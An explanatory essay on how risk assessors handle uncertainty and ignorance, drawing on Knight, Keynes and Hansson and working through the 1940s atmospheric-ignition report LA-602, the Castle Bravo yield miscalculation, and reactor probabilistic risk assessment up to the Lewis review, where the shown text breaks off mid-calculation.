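# What was not known about new technologies: ignorance and uncertainty in risk assessment, from the atomic bomb to advanced AI

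## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance: the basic distinctions

Risk assessment is the attempt to estimate what harm a technology may do and how likely that harm is. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) dates the field to the late 1960s, when public concern about new technologies was growing and managers and regulators wanted figures on which to base decisions. If everyone knew whether a factory was going to explode, nobody would talk about a risk of explosion. People assess risks when they don't know what will happen. With a new technology, such as the atomic bomb in the 1940s or advanced AI today, they may not know what could happen either.

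The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of the word "risk". If smoking gives someone a 10% chance of lung cancer, people may use "risk" to mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10% chance. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, and their sense is the most useful for judging new technologies. In this sense, risk means that people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or can estimate them from data. Uncertainty, as a technical term, means that people can list the outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. Ignorance means that some possible outcomes are missing from the list.

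Suppose a firm has made a new gas for household refrigerators. Leaks are a matter of risk, because the compressor is an old model and repair records for several hundred thousand machines show how often its seals leak. Factory workers will breathe small amounts of the gas for years, and the firm's doctors worry that this could damage their livers. That harm is a matter of uncertainty, because the doctors have no data from which to estimate how likely it is. Ignorance concerns harms that the assessors have not thought of. For example, bacteria in damp soil might turn leaked gas into a second compound that seeps into wells and damages people's kidneys. The assessors could not give this example themselves, because any harm they can name is one they have already thought of.

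### Knight and Keynes in 1921

The distinction between risk and uncertainty is usually named after the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) set out to explain why businesses make profits when perfect competition should push prices down to costs. Hazards of known frequency could not be the reason, because businesses can treat them as ordinary expenses. A champagne maker knows roughly what proportion of his bottles will burst, and adds the loss to his costs as he does wages. Insurance makes the losses from fire similarly predictable by pooling many buildings. Knight concluded that profit must come from the hazards that nobody can treat this way.

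Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chance of rolling a six on a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer cannot calculate the chance that a building will burn in this way, but can estimate it by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because his situation is too unlike any other for him to collect similar cases. He still makes an estimate, and he has some sense of how good it is. He can express either the estimate or his confidence in it as a fraction. Knight thought this caused much confusion, because "three chances in four" looks the same whether it comes from fire records or a hunch.

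*Risk and uncertainty*, an essay on an internet forum, objects that people who use this distinction rarely say what a "known" probability is, and that they treat it as all or nothing. That seems a fair criticism of many of Knight's followers, but less so of Knight himself, who wrote that cases range continuously from a uniform group of insurable hazards to a wholly unique judgement, and that neither extreme occurs in practice. For example, if the refrigerator firm's new gas runs at a higher pressure than the old one, the leak records from the old machines are still evidence, but those machines are not quite the same kind of case as the new ones.

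John Maynard Keynes, the English economist, published his own account of probability in the same year, starting from logic. For Keynes, a probability is a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and he saw no reason why every such relation should have a number. If a thunderstorm breaks over a man out walking, his chance of getting home alive falls, but not by any definite amount. Sometimes probabilities cannot even be compared. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes thought, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. He also denied that there must be a true figure that the walker merely fails to know. Statistics on deaths by lightning would be new evidence, which would give a new probability rather than reveal the old one.

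Keynes added a second quantity, the weight of an argument, meaning the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing white is one half for both urns, but the first estimate rests on more evidence. Weight surely has some practical importance for new products, though Keynes was not sure it had much in general. A toxicologist might call the refrigerant "probably harmless" after a week with twenty rats or after thirty years of factory health records, and a regulator would be foolish to treat the two statements alike.

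### The roulette table and the jungle

Students of decision theory later learned the definitions from *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that Hansson quotes. Under risk, each action leads to one of a set of possible outcomes, and the decision-maker knows the probability of each. Under uncertainty, each action still has a set of possible outcomes, but the probabilities are "completely unknown or are not even meaningful". Neither definition covers a possible outcome that has been left out of the set. Knight had at least acknowledged such outcomes when, near the end of a list of what makes business uncertain, he added for completeness events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

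Writers have never agreed on how to use these terms. Some later writers extended "uncertainty" to include outcomes nobody has identified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records "decision under ignorance" as a term for deciding without any information about probabilities, which is different from not knowing the outcomes. *The concept of ignorance in a risk assessment and risk management context* (2010) finds that most definitions of ignorance mention both a poor basis for probabilities and incomplete knowledge of the outcomes. It proposes tying the word instead to a lack of scientific understanding of what drives the consequences. There is a practical reason to reserve "ignorance" for unidentified outcomes. The refrigerator firm can pay for a study of liver damage, but it won't pay for one of soil bacteria because nobody there has a reason to ask for it.

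Hansson illustrates the difference with a casino and a jungle. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel can calculate every probability. An explorer entering an unexplored jungle knows that it has tigers and poisonous snakes, but can only guess at the chance of an attack. The jungle presumably also holds species that nobody has described, from microbes to large animals, and some of them may be dangerous. Hansson thinks decisions about new technology resemble the explorer's, but risk analysts often proceed as if they were in the casino. He calls this the tuxedo syndrome. He worries that it creates an illusion of control, in which analysts and the people they advise believe they know what the risks are and how large they are, when they do not. The refrigerator firm would be making this mistake if it gave liver damage a probability of 1 in 100,000 in its report only because the form had a column for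 probabilities.

Some simplifying is unavoidable, though. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, strictly, only textbook dice and coins have fully known probabilities, so anyone who makes a decision "under risk" has chosen to treat the probabilities as known. An engineer designing a product doubts a few parts at a time and takes the others for granted. It must remain possible to reconsider what was taken for granted. In Hansson's example, a man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is unloaded. When somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, the man can refuse without being inconsistent.

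A follower of Bayesian decision theory would reject much of this, holding that a rational person gives every statement about the world a definite probability. Uncertainty then always becomes risk, even if the probabilities are only personal. Hansson replies that no human mind could do this, since people have to treat a great deal as simply true in order to think about anything. A more basic limit is that the refrigerator firm cannot give a probability to a statement about wells that nobody there has formulated.

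The risk of a new technology cannot be estimated by counting accidents, because the technology has not been in use long enough to have an accident record. Records from an older technology apply only if nothing important has changed, and severe accidents may be so rare that even decades of use produce too few for a reliable estimate.

Testing removes some of the ignorance about a new technology. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies of many builds, including infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inflating air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers substantially reduced the injuries only after studying real accidents.

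### Expected harm

Professional risk analysts often use "risk" for a number: the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm, added up over all the events. The clearer name for it is expected harm. The calculation itself goes back to the seventeenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the habit of calling the result "risk" to an American study of reactor accidents from 1975. If event *i* has probability *pᵢ* and does harm *hᵢ*, then

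expected harm = *p₁h₁* + *p₂h₂* + … + *pₙhₙ*

Suppose a million of the new refrigerators are in use. In any year, each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of starting a fire that kills two people and a 1 in 500,000 chance of a leak that suffocates one. That comes to 2/1,000,000 + 1/500,000, or four millionths of a death a year per refrigerator, and four deaths a year for the million refrigerators.

The figure is useful for comparing one refrigerant with another, but it can be the same for different situations. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths both give an expected harm of one death, yet Hansson notes that there are moral reasons for treating one of these risks as worse than the other. The figure also leaves out who bears the risk and who profits.

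For new technology, the bigger problem is *n*, the number of events on the list. Liver damage has no probability to multiply by, and the poisoned wells are not on the list at all. The four expected deaths a year cover only fires and suffocation. Treating that figure as the total expected harm from the refrigerant assumes that the expected harm from everything else is zero. Engineers have long guarded against such omissions without having a theory of them. Hansson gives the example of a plant where the calculated probability of fire is so low that sprinklers wouldn't pay for themselves. Installing them may still be wise, because fires can start in ways that nobody included in the calculation.

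### Lack of knowledge and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough, rather than from chance variation in the thing itself. Knight used an urn of red and black balls to show this. One man knows only that the urn holds both colors, and would have to bet as if the odds were even. Another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Counting the balls would give the first man the knowledge he lacks, but neither man would know which ball comes out next.

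The difference matters when there are many cases. Suppose the firm's engineers have fitted a new valve and think it equally likely that 1% or 5% of the valves will fail each year. For a single refrigerator, the chance of failure averages out at 3%. But for 100,000 refrigerators, the engineers should expect close to 1,000 or close to 5,000 failures, not the 3,000 that the average implies. Pooling many machines evens out the luck of each valve, as it does for the champagne maker, but it can't even out a mistake about the failure rate, because that mistake applies to every valve.

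The boundary between chance and missing knowledge can move. Knight worried that someone who knew everything about a die and how it was thrown would be certain of the result. Still, a firm can usually tell the two apart by asking whether more research would reduce the doubt. Research could show whether a gas harms the liver, for example, so doubt about that comes from missing knowledge.

### Unknown unknowns

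Epistemic uncertainty includes things people know they are missing, usually called "known unknowns", and things they don't know they are missing, called "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, made these terms famous at a press briefing in 2002, but weapons buyers in the United States were already using them in the late 1960s. For the refrigerator firm, the liver question is a known unknown, while the wells are an unknown unknown because the assessors don't know they are missing something relevant.

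The Australian psychologist Smithson points out in *How can we know unknown unknowns?* that ignorance is always attributed by someone to someone. A soil chemist can say that the firm is unaware of the wells, but the firm cannot say this about itself, because it would have to know about the wells to mention them. Smithson's first advice to anyone looking for such gaps is therefore to spend time with people who know different things.

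Smithson also separates plain unawareness from false conviction, where people think they know something and are wrong. If the firm's chemists believe that the gas never breaks down, because it didn't in a dry steel tank, they have a false conviction and would confidently give a wrong answer about soil. Chemists who had never considered soil would simply be unaware, which is perhaps more hopeful because they would have no view to defend.

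### Hindsight, and four ways of not knowing

Historians of technology are handicapped by knowing what happened. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and others asked people to estimate the chances of coming political events, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. According to Smithson, people tended to recall higher estimates than they had given for the events that occurred. A historian who reads a forty-year-old safety report knowing what damage followed can make the same error, and find warnings in it that no reader saw at the time.

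"They didn't know" can describe at least four situations. Sociologists have since drawn up finer typologies, but these four are the most important for a historian to distinguish. Suppose that twenty years have passed and doctors have traced the kidney disease to the refrigerant.

- Nobody could have known. When the firm launched the gas, no laboratory could measure the compound at the concentrations found in wells, and no biologist had described the bacteria.
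- Nobody asked. The instruments existed and the bacteria were in the textbooks. A few weeks' work would have shown the reaction, but the assessors thought of refrigerants as a matter of fires and leaks.
- Someone knew and was not heard. A soil chemist had found the compound and written to the ministry, where an official filed the letter under agriculture.
- Someone knew and hid it. The firm's own laboratory found the compound in the second year, and the directors kept the result to themselves.

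All four would have seemed the same to the ministry's assessors, because the wells were not on their list. The historian has to tell them apart using different kinds of evidence: what instruments could detect at the time, what tests people ordered, who wrote to whom, and what is in the company's files. Blame and remedy also differ from case to case. Broader testing would have helped where nobody asked, but it does little when directors withhold the results.

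Sometimes nobody could have known about a harm, even when people were looking for it. Hansson imagines a substance that raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5% among a thousand exposed people. That adds five cases to about a hundred, and chance alone can easily change the total by ten. But five extra cases of a liver cancer that almost nobody otherwise gets would stand out at once.

"Nobody asked" needs the most care, because there is no end to the questions that nobody asks about a new product, and in hindsight people pick out the one that mattered. They also forget the alarms that came to nothing. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning against the production of polywater, supposedly a new form of water, because it might spread at the expense of ordinary water and end life on Earth. Scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson, who offers four informal criteria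 for deciding when dangers that nobody can name deserve attention, argues that if everyone had heeded the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and people might still believe in polywater.

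## Two nuclear weapons calculations: atmospheric ignition (1942 to 1946) and Castle Bravo (1954)

In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project wanted to know whether the bomb would set the Earth's atmosphere on fire. The danger was as great as the one feared from polywater, but chemists could settle the polywater question in a laboratory, while the obvious test for atmospheric ignition was to explode the bomb.

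### Teller's question

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the stars and needs enormous heat. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller hoped to build a bomb this way. He discussed it in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 with a small group of theorists that, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), included Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller also saw that the bomb might fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea, and that the heat from that could start more fusion until the reaction spread around the planet.

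J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool by giving off radiation. Compton later recalled agreeing with him that more experiments were needed. But Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and concluded that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he told an interviewer in 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023).

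Bethe went on to lead the theorists at Los Alamos. He estimated that neither the temperature nor the pressure of the first bomb would be high enough to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, and *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that the physicists therefore could not strictly call ignition impossible. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Nuclear Secrecy, has seen only references to it. It is therefore hard to say exactly what argument the project's leaders had when they exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

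Most of the physicists seem to have thought the question was settled. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy just New Mexico or the whole world. But James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, wrote that the Trinity flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller assured Fermi in a letter that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make his assurance about the hydrogen bomb more convincing.

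The question came up again in 1946, as the United States prepared to explode a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, warned Bethe that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in new territory. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the case for safety had been weak. The underwater test went ahead in July.

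The surviving report, LA-602, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity and about three weeks after the underwater test. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) puts it about six months before Trinity, a common mistake that makes the decision to go ahead look better documented than it was.

### The argument of LA-602

Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated the gain and the loss over a range of temperatures and compared the two.

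For the gain, they took the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous reaction. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. The most energetic result they had to consider was a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy released. The energy that fusion adds each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is then

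gain = ½ × *n* × (average of *σv*) × 17.7 MeV

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *σ* is the cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to the other. The factor of one half avoids counting each collision twice, once for each nucleus.

Nobody knew *σ*, so the three physicists used the physical size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. They kept this value at all speeds in one version of the calculation and reduced it for slower nuclei in the other, because nuclei repel each other and the slow ones rarely touch.

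The air loses energy when hot nuclei pass some of theirs to the electrons around them, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. At a safety factor of 3, the air radiates away three units of energy for each unit it gets from fusion, so it cools and the reaction dies out. The reaction could spread only if the factor were below 1.

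They found that it was above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, because more of the nuclei overcame their repulsion, and reached a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes the physicists as calling this feature "disquieting". But 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, and Wiescher and Langanke put the air heated by a nuclear explosion at a few million. Reaching 10 MeV would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the size of a house. Even then, the physicists expected an additional loss, because X-rays crossing such a large fireball would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of the electrons' energy.

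The figure of 1.6 is also more reassuring than it looks, because the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by choosing the worse assumption where they were unsure. For example, they assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. They also considered reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, in case the explosion raised clouds of steam from the ocean, and judged that these reactions would add little.

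They ended the report with their remaining doubts. The air might conceivably burn in a more complicated way than the one they had analysed. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when a laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data mattered. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, concluded that igniting the oceans would take twenty times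 as much deuterium as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an article about a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage that made it famous. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Buck also has him say that it would be better to live under Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting a chance of nearly three in a million.

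In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) looked for the origin of the figure. He found no probability in LA-602, and nothing from which to calculate one. When he asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and thought it "far, far too large". Kent believes Compton probably did say it, since he seems never to have corrected Buck. That inference may be too generous to Buck, because according to Nautilus, many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

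If Compton did give this figure, it is better evidence of the risk he would accept than of the actual risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. That might have seemed tolerable in a war that was killing tens of millions. But the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and it treats a small chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain deaths of 7,000 people.

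In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited Compton's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a reason for concern, and wanted the calculations repeated on a modern computer. Bethe replied the next year that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right that chance variation played no part in whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A bomb of that kind either can ignite the air or cannot, so a hundred Trinity tests would all have had the same result. Any probability had to describe the physicists' knowledge, including the chance that they had made a mistake. Later writers on particle colliders proposed a formula for including that chance. By 1976 Bethe could reasonably say "impossible" because he had the Oak Ridge measurements and the results of three decades of nuclear tests. In July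 1945 there were no measurements of nitrogen fusion. Even someone who trusted Bethe's estimates completely could have asked how often physicists of his ability get such estimates wrong, and nobody seems to have worked out an answer.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside the project had a say. According to a reader's comment on Nuclear Secrecy, Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no evidence the scientists told civilian leaders about the question. Hitler did hear of a similar risk. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control, and got no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted", but Germany set its bomb project aside for practical reasons.

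### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Bravo, was the first in the Operation Castle series. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the forecast yield as 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the forecast and almost twice the top of the range. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers had treated lithium-7 as inert, but it also reacted and added greatly to the explosion.

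Within hours, radioactive fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. In the official history *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation before or during the emergency evacuations. Fallout also sickened the 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September. Sonicbomb, a website on nuclear tests, links the public reaction to the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests.

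The unexpected yield does not fully explain the harm to the islanders. A later test in the series, Yankee, yielded 13.5 megatons, nearly as much as Bravo. Yet a person living on Rongelap throughout the series would have received about 1.7 roentgens of radiation from Yankee and 180 from Bravo. The crews had mounted the two bombs differently, and the winds were different. Kunkle and Ristvet think Bravo contaminated the islands mainly because debris fell out of the stratosphere much sooner than the planners had expected.

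The planners based their expectations largely on one earlier test. In November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike, also in the Marshall Islands, with a yield of 10.4 megatons. Nobody knew how the fallout from such a large explosion would behave, so the organisers evacuated Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, before the test. They also asked scientists whether the explosion could cause a tsunami by triggering an underwater landslide, or cool the whole Earth by throwing dust into the upper atmosphere. The scientists thought both unlikely, and neither happened. Surveys after the test detected surprisingly little fallout, and none above the normal background on Ujelang.

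After that, the precautions seemed excessive. Military budgets were also shrinking, and the planners of Castle were told to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders, but to fire only if inhabited islands were in no danger. People were still living on Rongelap, 125 miles away, when Bravo went off. A year earlier the navy had considered an exclusion zone that might have required removing them for security reasons, but it redrew the boundary so that they could keep their fishing grounds.

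### What someone could have checked beforehand

Both calculations involved a reaction that was not well enough understood. How readily nitrogen fuses was not known, so LA-602 used about the largest value thought possible, and any error was likely to mean that the air was safer than the report suggested. The designers of Bravo left lithium-7 out of their calculation, which amounts to giving its reaction a value of zero, so any error there could only make the bomb more powerful than forecast. An outsider could have noticed this difference before either bomb exploded, without knowing the true values.

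The two groups also had to answer different kinds of questions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another, so their conclusion could be right even if they were far wrong about the temperatures a bomb would produce. The designers of Bravo needed the yield itself, and every reaction they left out changed it. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons presumably covered doubts about the reactions they had included, but it could not account for a reaction they had assumed would not occur.

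Earlier forecasters had been more cautious. Before Mike, they expected 10 megatons but allowed for an outside possibility of 50, five times the best guess. Applying the same multiple to Bravo would have given an upper limit of 30 megatons, well above the actual 15. Other results in Operation Castle also suggest that such a wide range would have been justified. Sonicbomb records another test that yielded more than twice its forecast and one that yielded far less.

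The mistake about lithium-7 was a false conviction, in Smithson's sense, since the designers knew the lithium was there and believed it would do nothing. Physicists could probably have corrected that belief by measuring the reaction more thoroughly. But lithium-7 is easy to single out in hindsight. Bomb designers make many simplifications and cannot test them all before each explosion. They can at least choose which to test first by asking which way an error would push the result.

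That check works only for things someone has thought to include or deliberately left out. It would not have found the more complicated way of burning that LA-602 raised as a concern, because that process could not then be described well enough to calculate anything. Wiescher and Langanke also name a reaction that LA-602 did not consider, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and some of that carbon-14 is still in people's bodies.

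## Calculating the chance of a reactor accident, 1957 to 2011

LA-602 only had to show that a bomb could not ignite the air, but nobody could show that a nuclear power station would never have a disaster. The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. American regulators in the 1950s wanted to know how likely this was, but the core of a commercial reactor had never melted, so they could not estimate the likelihood from past accidents.

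### One in a million

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of major accidents known as WASH-740. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives WASH-740's worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The AEC had polled experts on the probability of such an accident and put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Some experts had refused to give a number because, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), they thought doing so would encourage the belief that the probability could be known.

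Regulators had for some time wanted assurance that the chance of a reactor disaster was as low as one in a million. In 1950 a committee worried about the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, wrote that proof of such a low probability would dispel its concerns. General Electric, which ran Hanford for the government, tried in 1953 to calculate the probability by breaking a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions, but gave up after eight months. The engineers had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and they and the statisticians did not know each other's fields.

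In 1964 Congress's committee on atomic energy asked the AEC to update WASH-740. Reactors had become larger since 1957, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. To put this in context, the AEC obtained two estimates of the probability of a major accident. A contractor working from the short operating record could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of a reactor's operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. The other estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the equipment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought these figures useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

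Operating experience could not have given a much better answer. If the chance of an accident is *p* per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the chance of having none in *N* reactor-years is about e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5% when *pN* is 3. So 500 reactor-years without an accident make it unlikely that *p* is above 3/500, or about 1 in 170, but they give little indication of how far below that it is. To support a claim of one in a million per reactor-year with the same kind of evidence, the industry would need 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or 30,000 years of running a hundred reactors.

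### Event trees and fault trees

The alternative was to work out the probability of the accident from the probabilities of smaller failures, which are common enough to count. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers now use it in many industries, and some researchers want to apply it to AI. It relies on two kinds of diagram. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes both as ways of picking a manageable part out of the billions of possible chains of events in a reactor. An event tree starts from one mishap and traces everything that could follow. A fault tree, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for American missiles, traces a failure back to its causes.

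Suppose that a small pipe in a reactor leaks once in 100 years. Emergency water should then flow in through either of two valves, and if none arrives, the core melts. The event tree therefore has one branch for water and one for no water. To find the probability of the second branch, the analyst draws a fault tree. No water arrives if the power fails or if both valves stay shut. Where either of two failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. Where it takes both, the analyst multiplies. Say the power fails on 1 occasion in 10,000 and each valve sticks on 1 occasion in 500. Then

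chance that both valves stick = 1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000

chance of no water = 1/10,000 + 1/250,000, or about 1/10,000

With one leak every 100 years, that comes to about one core melt in a million reactor-years. In a real study, analysts use far larger trees for many starting events and add up the results.

### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying is correct only if the valves fail independently. But they may come from the same faulty batch, or the same mechanic may have fitted both of them backwards. Hansson illustrates the effect with the same figures for two valves. If 5% of valve failures have a cause that strikes both valves, the chance that both stick is about 5% × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000. That is 25 times the earlier answer, and it doubles the estimate for the core melt. Adding a third valve would barely lower the chance if the shared cause struck all three, even though multiplying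 would give 1 in 125 million.

When a single cause disables several parts of a safety system, engineers call it common-cause failure. The AEC and the reactor makers had argued about it since 1969, when E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, raised the possibility that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. A typical plant needs a rapid shutdown about once a year, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 reactors, that would mean about one failure a year. General Electric put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion, which Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called "nonsense". The company probably got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures as if they were independent.

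A connected failure had already happened at a reactor in West Germany, where a single defect had disabled the shutdown system's relays. Government staff later used that case to make a simple estimate, which Lewis and colleagues report. Reactors of the usual Western type, cooled by ordinary water, had by then run for 659 reactor-years with this one known failure. If operators test the system monthly, such a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. So the chance that the system is disabled when an emergency occurs is 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. That is lower than Epler's estimate, but more than 20 billion times General Electric's.

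In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The fire reached systems that engineers had counted as backups for one another.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the first full calculation. The Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, took three years and employed nearly 60 experts. Many at the AEC wanted a result that would let them get rid of WASH-740, whose casualty figures opponents of nuclear power liked to quote. Commissioner James Ramey feared that the new study would make things worse, and said he was against it if it showed the loss of even one life. He dropped his opposition in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the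 chance of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million. Wellock calls that estimate "more judgment than method", since the team had done little work on the fault trees by then.

Based on the finished trees, the draft of August 1974 put the chance of an accident at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report of October 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000. The final estimate was 50 times the figure that regulators had long repeated. The team also concluded that most such accidents would do less harm than people feared.

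Regulators had judged designs largely by whether a reactor could survive the sudden break of its biggest pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, which regulators had neglected, contributed more to the risk. A big break is rare, and automatic equipment has to deal with it within moments. Small leaks are more frequent and develop slowly, so operators have time to help or to make mistakes.

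Few people read that far into the report, which came with an executive summary comparing reactor accidents with air crashes, hurricanes and other familiar dangers. Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Her comparison showed the confusion Knight had complained about in 1921, because poker odds follow from a known pack of cards, while the reactor odds depended on limited failure records, engineers' opinions and a list of accidents that might be incomplete.

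### The Lewis review

After fierce criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. They judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five, which would put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The reviewers thought this factor was too small but did not suggest another.

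One of their examples shows how soft the numbers could be. Control rods stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, and Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a trillion, and the team took this as the lower limit. For the upper limit, the team assumed that whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that the others fail too, which gives 1 in a million. They then took the geometric mean, the square root of the two limits multiplied together:

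√(1/1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000) = 1/1,000,000,000

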